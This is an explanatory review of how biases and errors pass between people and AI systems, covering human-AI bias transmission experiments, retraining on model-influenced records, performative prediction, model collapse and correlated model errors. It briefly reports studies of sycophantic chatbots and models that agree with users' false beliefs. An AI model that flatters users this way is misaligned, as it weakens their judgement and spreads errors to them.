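Published notes may also reach more people, which would increase both the benefit of correct notes and the harm from wrong ones. In July 2026, Elon Musk said that X would send users direct messages about posts that receive a note (Campbell, 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*).

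Even unpublished drafts can do harm. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note that wrongly dated a video of a Boston protest to 2017. The note never passed X's approval process, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them that is no longer online. Contributors can likewise see each draft of a collaborative note while they are still correcting it.

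Community Notes still covers divisive topics poorly. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports on an October 2026 study by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. NewsGuard collected posts with false claims about the US midterm elections and found no public note on 93.1% of them. Better drafts may not help much if the two sides can't agree on any note. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* warns that even an accurate, neutrally worded correction may not get enough support from raters to appear.

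## How do small errors grow as they pass between people and AI?

Contributors on X correct an AI's drafts, but people who work with an AI can also pick up its errors. If the AI learned a small bias from people, the people who then use it can end up with a larger one. In the best-known experiment on this, a bias of 3 percentage points in one group of people became 15 points in an AI and then about 6 points in a second group of people. All of the amplification happened in the AI, largely because the answers it learned from were noisy.

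### Sad faces and happy faces

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. They leaned this way mostly at the start, giving that answer in 56.7% of the first quarter of trials and 51.9% of the rest.

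The researchers then trained an image-classification neural network on these 5,000 answers. They tested it on 300 new sets, half of them sad, and it answered "more sad" 65.3% of the time.

Next, 50 new participants judged 150 sets on their own. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time, so they had almost no bias overall. For each of the next 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the network's and could then change their own. When the two answers differed, they changed theirs 32.7% of the time.

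Switching shows only that people relied on the network, but their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's, show that their own judgement shifted. Of these first answers, 56.3% were "more sad", and the share rose from 50.7% in the first 50 trials to 61.4% in the last 50. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the shift lasts.

In a human-only version, a second group of people took the network's place. They saw 100 sets of faces with the first group's answers, then judged ten new sets. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the first group. A third group then worked with the second group's answers, and the share of "more sad" among its own first answers barely changed, from 50.6% to 51.5%. This third group had much less bias to learn than the people who worked with the network, so the results compare the whole human-only chain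 with the whole human-AI chain and don't show that people resist each other's biases.

### The AI's answers and the AI's label

Two further groups of 50 separated the effect of the network's answers from the effect of believing that answers came from an AI. One group saw the network's answers but thought they were another person's, and the other saw people's answers but thought they were an AI's.

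| Real source of the answers | Source participants believed in | Rise in "more sad" first answers (points) | Switched when the source disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 | 32.7% |
| AI | Another person | 3.9 | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 2.5 | 31.8% |
| People | Another person | 0.9 | 11.3% |

The label affected whether people switched answers more than the answer itself did. People switched to another person's answer 11% of the time, but 32% of the time if they thought an AI had produced it. The shift in people's own judgement depended more on the answers. Replacing people's answers with the network's added 3 to 4 points to that shift, while the AI label added about 2.

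Glickman and Sharot suggest that people learn an AI's bias more easily than another person's because the AI's answers are less noisy. That is plausible, but the network's bias was also about three times as large as that of the people it replaced, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of lower noise from that of larger bias.

Labelling a reply as AI-generated doesn't always change its effect. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports on a study of 2,405 people in which a single exchange with a flattering chatbot reduced their willingness to apologise or resolve a conflict by up to 28%. Telling them that the reply came from an AI made no difference. This may be because people readily trust an answer that takes their side.

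### Why noisy answers make an AI more biased

A network that learns to predict people's answers can get more of them right by favouring the more common answer when the faces alone don't determine the answer. This effect should be larger when the answers are noisier. To test this, Glickman and Sharot trained the network on four sets of labels. In the table, a bias of 3 means that 53% of the labels or answers were "more sad".

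| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Bias of the labels | Bias of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct, except for 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random, with a slight lean | 50% | 3 | 50 |

When the labels are random, the faces don't help predict them. A network that always answers "more sad" matches 53% of the labels, while one that gives this answer at random 53% of the time matches only 0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2%. Training therefore favours the first network, which increases the bias towards "more sad" from 3 percentage points above an even split to 50, the largest possible.

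Participants' answers were somewhere in between. Suppose that out of 100 sets, 35 are clearly sad, 35 are clearly happy and 30 are close to the middle. People are right on 70% of the clear sets and answer "more sad" on 60% of the close ones. Their total number of "more sad" answers is

35 × 0.7 + 35 × 0.3 + 30 × 0.6 = 53

A network that learned these tendencies perfectly and always gave the more likely answer would choose "more sad" for the 35 sad sets and all 30 close ones, or 65 in total. This invented example is designed to match the measured 53% and 65%. The real network was right on only 66% of the sets, far fewer than the ideal network would be, so it probably also gave the more common answer in some cases that weren't close.

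Averaging many reviewers' scores reduces noise without changing their bias, but training a classifier on noisy answers can turn the noise into more bias. If the moderation team's reviewers remove 60% of borderline posts, a model trained on their decisions may suggest removing nearly all of them. Adding reviewers wouldn't help if the company labelled each post by majority vote, because most reviewers would vote to remove any given borderline post. If the model showed the 60% figure instead of recommending a decision, the bias would stay the same, at least until reviewers started treating 60% as a recommendation to remove the post.

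### Biased and accurate advice

An AI's bias doesn't have to come from people, and people can also learn from an AI that is right. In Glickman and Sharot's second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of 100 moving dots went from left to right. They worked with three simple programs presented as AI. One was always right, one overestimated by 25 points on average, and one made random errors of about the same size.

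People completed 30 trials with each program. They gave their own estimate first, then decided how much weight the program's answer should get, and only then saw that answer, so they couldn't copy it. Their average overestimate still rose from 0.6 points at the start to 2.7 with the biased program. The program that made random errors caused no detectable bias, and the accurate program reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5.

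Both effects were larger, and grew over time, in follow-up experiments where 50 people worked with a single program for five times as long. The biased program raised their estimates by about 5 points, and the accurate one cut their error by 3.6.

In the main experiment, the biased program didn't increase people's average error, which was 14.7 points. A 2-point shift is small compared with that error, and practice may have offset it. A company that tracked only its reviewers' overall accuracy could miss a shift like this.

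The participants seem to have missed it too. At the end, they rated each program's influence on them from 1 to 7, and gave the accurate program about a point more than the biased one. But Glickman and Sharot found no difference in the programs' actual influence. That finding needs caution because it compares a change in bias with a change in accuracy. Also, one of their two methods divides the change in bias by a starting bias close to zero, which makes the result very imprecise. The data show that people underestimated the biased program's influence relative to the accurate one's, but not by how much.

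### Pictures of financial managers

The third experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. Glickman and Sharot had it generate 100 headshots of financial managers, and 85% showed white men. In the United States, only 44.3% of financial managers are men of any race.

Participants saw six faces at a time, a man and a woman from each racial group (white, Asian and Black), and picked the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. Fifty people did this 100 times before and 100 times after looking at the generated headshots, which appeared three at a time for 1.5 seconds. The share of white men among their choices rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group of 50 people who looked at abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

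The control group makes it unlikely that people simply choose white men more often as the task goes on. But it doesn't show that the effect is specific to AI images, since ordinary photographs with the same share of white men might have produced it too.

### Advice that strengthens or reverses stereotypes

An AI can also push against a bias that people already have. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 people chose character traits to match their first impression of a stranger's face. Earlier ratings had measured how strongly people associate each trait with men or women. Without advice, participants chose more stereotypically male traits for men and more stereotypically female traits for women.

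Participants then judged new faces with advice they thought came from an AI. Stereotypical advice increased their bias, and advice that consistently went against the stereotypes reversed it.

In the second experiment, participants' final bias was 46% as large as the bias in stereotypical advice, but 29% as large as the bias in advice that went the other way. Participants started with a stereotypical bias, so stereotypical advice would seem to work better even if both kinds of advice shifted them equally. Averaging the two figures cancels out the starting bias and leaves a shift of about 38% of the bias in the advice. The same calculation gives between 29% and 48% across the four experiments.

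In the last two experiments, GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, wrote the advice as a short description based on traits the researchers supplied. GPT-3.5 never saw the faces, so these experiments show how people respond to biased text but not how biased the model is. Neutral descriptions removed participants' bias when GPT-3.5 had to use the supplied words. When it could phrase the descriptions freely, participants chose neutral traits less often and remained biased. So making an AI's output neutral may not be enough to make people's decisions neutral.

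### Racial preferences in hiring

Wrong advice can also introduce a bias that people didn't show before. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 jobs with a simulated AI. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two white candidates and two from another racial group were equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was clearly less qualified. Anyone who avoided the fifth candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

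University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that people without AI chose white and non-white applicants equally often. This fits the results for high-paid jobs, where white candidates were in the majority in 49% of rounds. But for low-paid jobs, the figure was 41% without AI and 54% with a neutral AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

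Participants followed a biased AI closely. Wilson and colleagues based the moderate level of bias on tests of real language models. For high-paid jobs, the AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. When the researchers reversed the AI's preference, the AI favoured white candidates 26% of the time, and participants did so 25% of the time.

The researchers also tested a severe bias, where the AI recommended only white candidates or only candidates from the other group. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) write in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that participants resisted only when the bias was this extreme. Even then, most participants hardly resisted, favouring the group the AI preferred in 85% to 91% of rounds.

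People who dismissed the AI's recommendations could still be influenced by them. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by an average of only 4 points when a severe bias matched common stereotypes about which groups hold which jobs, but by 49 points when it went against those stereotypes. This exploratory analysis suggests that people are better at discounting a bias they recognise.

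The design made it fairly easy to follow the AI. The candidates were equally qualified and participants had little time, so a recommendation was a convenient tiebreaker. The results might be different if following the AI meant rejecting someone who was clearly better. Wilson and colleagues also note that earlier studies disagree on whether people increase or reduce an AI's bias.

### After the AI is gone

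In the hiring and trait experiments, the advice was on the screen while people decided, so the results can't show whether the bias would remain without it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this with a simulated medical task. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from the main colour of the cells in a tissue sample. They judged 60 samples with an AI that made systematic errors, then 25 without it.

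In an earlier study by Vicente and Matute, participants kept making the AI's errors after they stopped receiving its help, even though the errors were noticeable and people did the task well unaided. The result supports Glickman and Sharot's main finding with a different task and research team. Vicente and Matute also cite a case study of clinicians whose own decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions.

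The 2026 experiments tested whether warnings help. Telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time protected them better than telling them it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also reduced how much bias they picked up. But in the third experiment, people who had AI advice and a warning still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

### How much people take on

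The experiments use different measures, but dividing the change in people's bias by the AI's own bias gives a rough comparison:

| Experiment | Bias of the AI | Share that people took on | Was the AI's answer visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 points | 42% on average, 75% in the last 50 trials | No |
| Moving dots | 25 points | 8%, or 20% in the longer follow-up | No |
| Character traits | Varied | 29% to 48% | Yes |
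| Hiring, high-paid jobs, moderate bias | 24 points | About 100% | Yes |
| Hiring, high-paid jobs, severe bias | 50 points | About 80% | Yes |

People generally took on no more bias than the AI had. The bias in the face experiment grew because the network multiplied it by 5 and people then took on 42% of the result, which roughly doubled the original bias (a loop gain of about 2). If the network had learned from nearly correct labels and kept the bias at 3 points, the same loop would have reduced the error, because people taking on the same share would have ended up with little more than 1 point of bias.

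The gain of 2 is a rough estimate. The confidence interval for the first group's bias runs from about 1 to 6 points, which alone would allow a gain between 1 and 6. The share people take on was also still rising when the experiment ended.

The experiment covered only one pass through the loop. Glickman and Sharot never retrained the network on the answers of the people it had influenced, so the "snowball effect" in their abstract is an inference. Repeated retraining could make the bias grow further or level off. Practice might counteract any growth, because participants working alone lost most of their initial bias after the first block of trials.

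Marin-Llobet and colleagues go further and argue that the feedback loop between people and AI already makes each generation of language models more biased than the last. Their article is a commentary, not an experiment. They cite studies in which many biases persisted or worsened in newer models, but this could have other causes. For example, they note that hidden biases tend to grow as models get larger, which doesn't require feedback from people.

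It's also unclear how far these results apply to current systems. The experiments used a small network, fixed programs, simulated recommendations, GPT-3.5 and an old version of Stable Diffusion. Newer models make fewer errors on many tasks, and people may learn from their accuracy as they did in the dot experiment. But Marin-Llobet and colleagues note that language models often pass direct tests for bias while still making biased decisions, which would make remaining errors harder for people to notice. Transmission also doesn't happen everywhere, since one forecasting study found no detectable sign of it.

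## What happens when a model is retrained on decisions it influenced?

The face experiment stopped after one pass through the loop, but companies and hospitals retrain models on records that earlier versions influenced. When people accept a wrong prediction and record it as fact, the next model can learn the error. Correct predictions can also cause problems, because people may act on them and prevent the harm, and a model trained on those records then learns to underestimate the risk in similar cases.

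### Wrong predictions that enter the records

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated the first problem with data on 31,269 patients from an intensive care unit in Boston, about 10% of whom died. A model predicted which patients would die. The researchers worried that after a wrong prediction of death, clinicians might replace treatment with palliative care, and the patient would then die, making the prediction look correct in the records.

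The simulation changed only the label, whereas in that story the outcome itself changes. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death and the simulated clinician trusted it, the researchers recorded a death. The same calculation therefore applies when a moderator approves a wrong suggestion to remove a post.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients will die whatever the treatment, and the other 900 will survive if treated but die if not. The model has a false positive rate of 20%, so it wrongly predicts that 180 of the 900 will die even with treatment. If clinicians always follow the model and withhold treatment from these patients, the next training set contains 280 deaths, 180 of them due to the model's mistakes. If they follow it half the time, the training set contains 190 deaths, 90 of them due to its mistakes.

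When the model was fully trusted, its false positive rate kept rising over successive updates. The researchers reset the alarm threshold after each update to bring the rate back to its starting level, but they set it using records that already contained false deaths. A model retrained every year did worse than one trained only on the earliest data, although it did better when there was no feedback loop.

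False positives increased more slowly when clinicians sometimes overruled the model. Adam and colleagues also simulated clinicians who trusted the model less as its false positive rate rose. This helped with one type of model but not with a random forest. The clinicians judged each model on the original, uncorrupted data, where the random forest's rising threshold made it look better, so they trusted it more.

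Standard measures can miss the problem. AUC, for example, is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. In one test, AUC stayed stable while false alarms kept increasing, because the model still ranked patients in much the same order. Checking predictions against the new records is worse, since the records increasingly match the model's predictions. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) gives conditions under which the measured errors in such a loop shrink to zero.

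### What slowed the errors

The most effective remedy in the 2020 simulations was to remove every new case that the model had flagged, whether or not the flag was right, before each update. This worked almost as well as removing only the false labels, which nobody could do in practice. But it also improved AUC when there was no feedback loop, so some of the gain did not come from breaking the loop.

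Models also deteriorated more slowly when they were retrained on all the data since the start rather than on the past year alone. Earlier research had recommended using only the past year, because models retrained that way adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system. A large original dataset protects a model in the same way. In one test, the false positive rate of a model trained on 100 patients rose from 5% to 25.4% after 40 new patients, while the rate for a model trained on 1,000 was still 5.1% after 440.

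In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), the same team studied the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a recorded outcome. The threshold that initially scored best on a common accuracy measure had a false positive rate of 19%. A stricter threshold, with a rate of 9%, did worse at first but better in the long run. Large neural networks also deteriorated faster than simple models when false alarms were common, because they were better at learning the false labels.

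In a simulation by Adam and colleagues, a model with a 20% false positive rate deteriorated less when people caught half of its false alarms than a model with a 10% rate and no human correction, although both initially added about the same number of false labels to the data. They explain that a stricter threshold removes only borderline errors, whereas the simulated people caught errors at random, including some that the model was confident about. This is encouraging for human-AI collectives, but real reviewers are probably more likely to miss the confident errors, so their corrections may help less.

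Three software methods for detecting mislabelled cases found randomly placed errors in data on people's incomes, but were worse at finding errors copied from a model. On a credit dataset, none of them did better than chance at finding copied errors.

All of these results come from simulations, many of them deliberately pessimistic. For evidence from a deployed system, Adam and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis of the property website Zillow, which found that the site's price estimates amplified errors in house prices, particularly when they were too high.

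### When human and model labels accumulate

New training data often include labels from both people and models. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a procedure that starts with only human labels. In each round, the developer adds *m* new human labels and *k* labels from the current model, then trains the next model on all the data collected so far.

Suppose a company starts with 1,000 human labels and adds 200 human and 800 model labels per round. After five rounds, 2,000 of its 6,000 labels, or one third, are human. With further rounds, the human share keeps falling towards 20%, the human share of each round's new labels.

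How far bias can grow depends on how much bias each training run adds. Let *δ* be the most that a model's bias can exceed the bias in its training data, and suppose the original human labels have no bias. In the worst case, the data eventually settle at a bias of *B* and the model at *B* + *δ*. Since 80% of the new labels come from the model, the data stop changing when

*B* = 0.8 × (*B* + *δ*)

This gives *B* = 4*δ* and a bias of 5*δ* in the model. If each training run adds at most 1 percentage point, the model's bias never exceeds 5 points. The general limit is

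*δ* × (*m* + *k*)/*m*

With equal numbers of human and model labels, the limit is 2*δ*. Without new human labels, there is no limit.

A small *δ* requires the model's outputs to match the statistics of its training data, which Taori and Hashimoto call consistent calibration. In their example, a model can't tell from a photo whether a woman is a doctor or a nurse, and two thirds of the women in the data are nurses. A model that always gives the likelier answer labels all of them as nurses, so with the numbers above, the share of women labeled as nurses in the data would rise from 67% to 89% after five rounds and then approach 93%. A model that answers "nurse" at random two thirds of the time would keep the share at 67%.

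As in the face experiment, always giving the likelier answer is right more often than answering at random. A company that cares about each decision would normally prefer the model that always answers "nurse", even though its labels make worse training data. The company could avoid this tradeoff by showing people the likelier answer and storing the probability separately.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory on three tasks. In the first, half of the images showed dogs, and the models' outputs matched the data closely. After 90 rounds in which 80% of new labels came from the model, the share of images it labeled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. When 50% of new labels came from the model, the share rose by 0.3 points. Accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset had grown tenfold.

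The second task was to label people in photos of activities such as cooking, where about 70% of the human labels were female. The first model labelled 90% of these people as female. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when 80% of the labels came from the model, and 95% when half did. Most of the amplification happened in the first training run, before any model labels entered the data, and using a larger share of human labels in later rounds did little to reverse it.

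In the third task, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, completed sentences. One version chose words partly at random, and its average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. The other searched for the most likely sentence, and its average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the theory had predicted. Training this second version five times as long made it imitate its training data more closely and kept the final average at 0.8. But the longer training also made it far worse at predicting new text, so it is hardly a practical remedy.

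The theory assumes that the people who supply the *m* labels are unaffected by the model. If they took on 42% of its bias, as people did on average in the face experiment, the limit in the example would rise from 5*δ* to 8.6*δ*. In the moderation team, every reviewer sees the model's suggestion before deciding, so the company may have no unaffected labels, even though a person made every decision.

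### Training on generated text

A similar loop can form when AI-generated text ends up in the training data of later models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that models deteriorate over generations when generated data replace human data. This deterioration is called model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that keeping the human data and adding the generated data to them limits the damage.

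Estimating an average shows why accumulating data helps. Suppose each generation of a model estimates an average using a same-sized batch of examples generated by its predecessor, and each batch's average differs from the predecessor's estimate by a random error with variance *v*. If each new batch replaces the old data, the variance of the estimate is 10*v* after ten generations and keeps growing. If the data accumulate, the batch in generation *t* makes up only 1/*t* of the total, so it adds *v*/*t*² to the variance. The total is 1.55*v* after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65*v*.

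But accumulating data doesn't stop a systematic error from growing if none of the new data come from humans. If every training run adds the same bias *δ*, the accumulated data dilute it to *δ*/*t* in generation *t*. The total bias still reaches 2.9*δ* after ten generations and 5.2*δ* after a hundred, and it has no upper limit. This growth may be too slow to matter over a few generations, but keeping the old data doesn't fully replace collecting new human data.

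People also choose which outputs to publish, which affects what later models learn from. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise. Each user sees two answers and posts the one they prefer, and the developer trains the next model only on posted answers. If users prefer agreement in 73% of the pairs that contain one answer of each kind, the share of agreeing answers rises to 27%, 37% and then 47% over three rounds. If they prefer the correction in 73% of those pairs, the share falls to 13%, 8% and then 4%. Users' choices can therefore filter out errors or spread them, depending on whether people recognise and prefer the right answer.

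### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A retraining loop can also fail when every prediction is right and every record is accurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts two medical examples. A prediction that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, which can cause the death. A prediction that a patient will probably return to hospital can lead to extra care that prevents the return. Researchers call both predictions performative because they influence the outcomes they predict.

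Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed what happens when a developer retrains a model on outcomes it influenced without accounting for the actions it prompted. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of an emergency without treatment and a 10% risk with it. A hospital treats anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%, and each new model learns only from the latest outcomes.

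| Model | Predicted risk | Hospital's response | Share who have an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | Treats the patients | 10% |
| Second | 10% | Stops treating them | 40% |
| Third | 40% | Treats them again | 10% |

Each model predicts exactly the rate in its training data. Yet an average of 25% of patients have an emergency over the alternating periods, compared with 10% if the hospital had never updated the first model. A second model that fitted its data badly and still predicted 40% would have kept the patients in treatment. Liley and colleagues show more generally that results can get worse even as the models fit their data better.

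The predictions may settle instead of alternating if the hospital gives more care to patients with a higher predicted risk. Suppose each point of predicted risk prompts enough care to lower the actual risk by half a point. If the first model predicts a risk of 40%, the extra care lowers the actual risk from 40% to 20%. The next model predicts 20%, so patients receive less care and their risk is 30%. With further retraining, both the predicted and actual risk approach 26.7%. The prediction is then accurate for patients who receive the care it prompts, but they are worse off than under the first model, when only 20% had an emergency. Liley and colleagues argue that neither a stable oscillation nor a score that predicts its own effect is desirable.

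Frequent retraining alone can't solve this. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which each new model changes the data again and therefore soon needs replacing. It gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest route, which then becomes congested because so many drivers take it.

One remedy is a hold-out group of randomly chosen patients whose doctors don't see the prediction. Their outcomes show what happens without the model's influence, but these patients may miss care that would have helped them. A developer can instead record who received treatment and estimate what each patient's risk would have been without treatment. This requires a model of the treatment's effect, and Adam and colleagues consider some proposals of this kind impractical.

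The best evidence on the size of the problem in a working hospital comes from CHARTwatch, a model that has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since October 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 consecutive alerts and used the results to simulate retraining. In the scenario closest to the real system, an alert gave a patient who would otherwise have died a 10% chance of survival. The researchers estimated that the resulting bias would lower AUC by less than 2 percentage points at any one retraining, though the losses would add up over time.

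Colacci and colleagues suggest removing patients who had an alert but no bad outcome, since the alert may have saved them. This may help, but it also removes ordinary false alarms. Suppose 40 of 100 flagged patients would die without an alert, and the alerts save 4 of them. Removing all 64 survivors to exclude those 4 misleading records leaves only flagged patients who died, so every remaining alert looks correct. AUC might not reveal this, because it measures how well the model ranks patients, not whether its predicted risks are realistic.

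Outcomes alone can't show whether a model that flags patients at risk of deteriorating needs an update. If fewer flagged patients deteriorate than before, the model may have become less accurate, or the staff may have become better at helping them. According to *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, these explanations are hardest to tell apart when another change, such as a new standard of care, affects treatment at the same time.

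Testing on existing users can also be misleading. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyse a worst case in which predictions come true for the people in the sample but fail in the wider population. They find that the more a model's predictions change the world, the less the model can learn from it, although retraining on the distorted sample can sometimes improve the guarantees on how well the model will do with new people.

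Another approach is to give the model its own earlier prediction as an input, so it can learn how predictions change outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) finds that this can greatly improve accuracy, but that the results depend heavily on the rule for choosing which prediction to issue. A rule that maximises accuracy can lead to too much or too little care. In the example with 40% and 10% risks, suppose the model must predict whether a patient will have an emergency. If it predicts an emergency, the hospital treats the patient, so the prediction comes true only 10% of the time. If it predicts no emergency, the hospital does nothing and the prediction is right 60% of the time. A rule that maximises accuracy would therefore predict no emergency and leave the patient untreated.

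## What happens when many people rely on the same few models?

When many people consult the same model, they can all repeat its mistakes on the same cases, even if they never meet and nobody retrains the model. Averaging their judgements then removes less error than it would if they had worked independently.

Suppose the moderation team's 25 reviewers again score the severity of a post independently, with a standard deviation of 20 points but no shared bias this time. The average of their scores has an expected squared error of 16. Now each reviewer privately asks the same model, whose errors also have a standard deviation of 20, and gives its score a weight of 40%. One reviewer's expected squared error falls from 400 to

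0.6² × 400 + 0.4² × 400 = 208

because two independent opinions are better than one. But the model makes the same error on a post whoever asks, so averaging shrinks only the reviewers' own part:

0.6² × 400/25 + 0.4² × 400 = 5.8 + 64 = 69.8

Each reviewer is more accurate, but the team's squared error has more than quadrupled. In practice, people word their questions differently and get somewhat different answers, which makes their errors less correlated.

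Forecasting tournaments show that seeing the same answers can make people more likely to be wrong together. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyses data from the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of people predicted world events. Forecasters on the same team, who saw each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters on different teams. Those who had only received the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. A popular model may have a similar effect on people who aren't on any team, because it gives them the same answers.

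### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using different models would help if they erred on different cases. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The error correlation between two models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of judges, the three models count as

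3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18

independent ones. Spiro's own figure of about 1.3 seems to be a slip.

This measure exaggerates how much the models share mistakes, because part of every forecaster's error comes from the randomness of the outcome, which is the same for all of them. If an event with a 30% chance happens, even a perfect forecaster has an error of −0.7. If every question had a true chance of 30%, and two forecasters misjudged it by unrelated amounts with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.90. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from earlier research on different questions.

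The Metaculus community forecast can be used to correct roughly for surprising outcomes, which affected it as well as the models. Its mean squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. Subtracting 0.084 from both the models' shared error and their total error leaves a correlation of about 0.5, at which three models are equivalent to 1.5 independent judges. The correlation would be higher if some of the community's error was avoidable.

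Questions with fixed answers avoid this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Some wrong options are probably more tempting than others, and people might choose those too. If the answer key had a mistake, two models that chose the correct answer would also be counted as agreeing on a wrong one.

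Newer models show a similar pattern. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts on 113 questions, while Grok 4's differed more. The researchers then searched for the best team of five forecasts from a pool of five models. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points out of 100, while excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own. These numbers are uncertain because the researchers chose the team and scored it on the same questions. Different forecasts don't guarantee weakly correlated errors, a distinction that Douven (2026) draws in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, but the larger drop without Grok 4 suggests that its differences were useful.

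### Have the models changed human forecasts?

Correlated models affect a human crowd only if people adopt their errors. Spiro looked for this on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro checked whether the community forecast had moved towards the three models' predictions between the last forecast before November 2022 and the first one after 1 February 2023.

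The community's forecasts moved somewhat towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But a forecast that moves towards the truth will often move towards the models too. After Spiro controlled for movement towards the truth, the models had no significant influence (p = 0.36). Spiro estimated that a gap of 10 percentage points between the models and the community moved the community's forecast by 0.23 points.

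This is weak evidence that the models had no influence. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.27 to 0.73 points of movement for a 10-point gap, which includes the 0.61 points that the community moved for a 10-point gap between it and the truth. So the data don't rule out that the models influenced forecasts as much as the truth did.

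Metaculus is also an unlikely place to find an effect. Its forecasters are experienced and were much more accurate than the models. The community forecast is a median, which barely moves if a small minority copy an AI. ChatGPT had been available for only two months when the second period began, and the test used predictions from later models that nobody could have consulted then. Spiro is the paper's only author, so an independent check would be valuable.

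Spiro also suggests that the models learned their biases from people. Before the launch, the community and the models tended to overestimate the chances of events in the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87. But that correlation is based on only five topics, and most of the models' forecasts were for questions from the same period. If fewer technology events happened than anyone expected, for example, both people and models would look biased in the same way.

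### A formal model of lock-in

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) consider a model that also learns from the people it advises. They argue that this feedback loop can make a population converge on a false belief that new evidence hardly changes.

In their formal model, one AI and *N* − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. In every round, each person makes a new, noisy measurement. The AI combines everyone's beliefs, and each person combines the AI's answer with their own measurements. The AI weights each person's belief by *λ*₁, and each person weights the AI's answer by *λ*₂, where a weight of 1 means counting it as fully as one's own evidence. People treat the AI's answer as independent, although it already contains their earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence again.

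Each piece of evidence goes from one person to the AI and back to *N* − 1 people. The loop gain is therefore

(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂

If the gain is above 1, the influence of old evidence grows faster than new measurements arrive, and beliefs have zero probability of converging on the true value. With a gain of 1.1, the first round's evidence counts 117 times as much after 50 passes. With a gain of 0.9, the repeated evidence fades and beliefs converge on the true value. For 100 people, the gain exceeds 1 when both weights are above 0.1.

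That threshold looks easy to cross partly because the weights stay the same however large the group is. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each member of a larger group less weight. If the AI gave each person a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), the gain would be *λ*₂, which is below 1 as long as people trust the AI less than their own evidence. The result also doesn't show how false the final belief would be, since it rules out convergence only on the exact truth, and a large group's early average could be very close to the truth.

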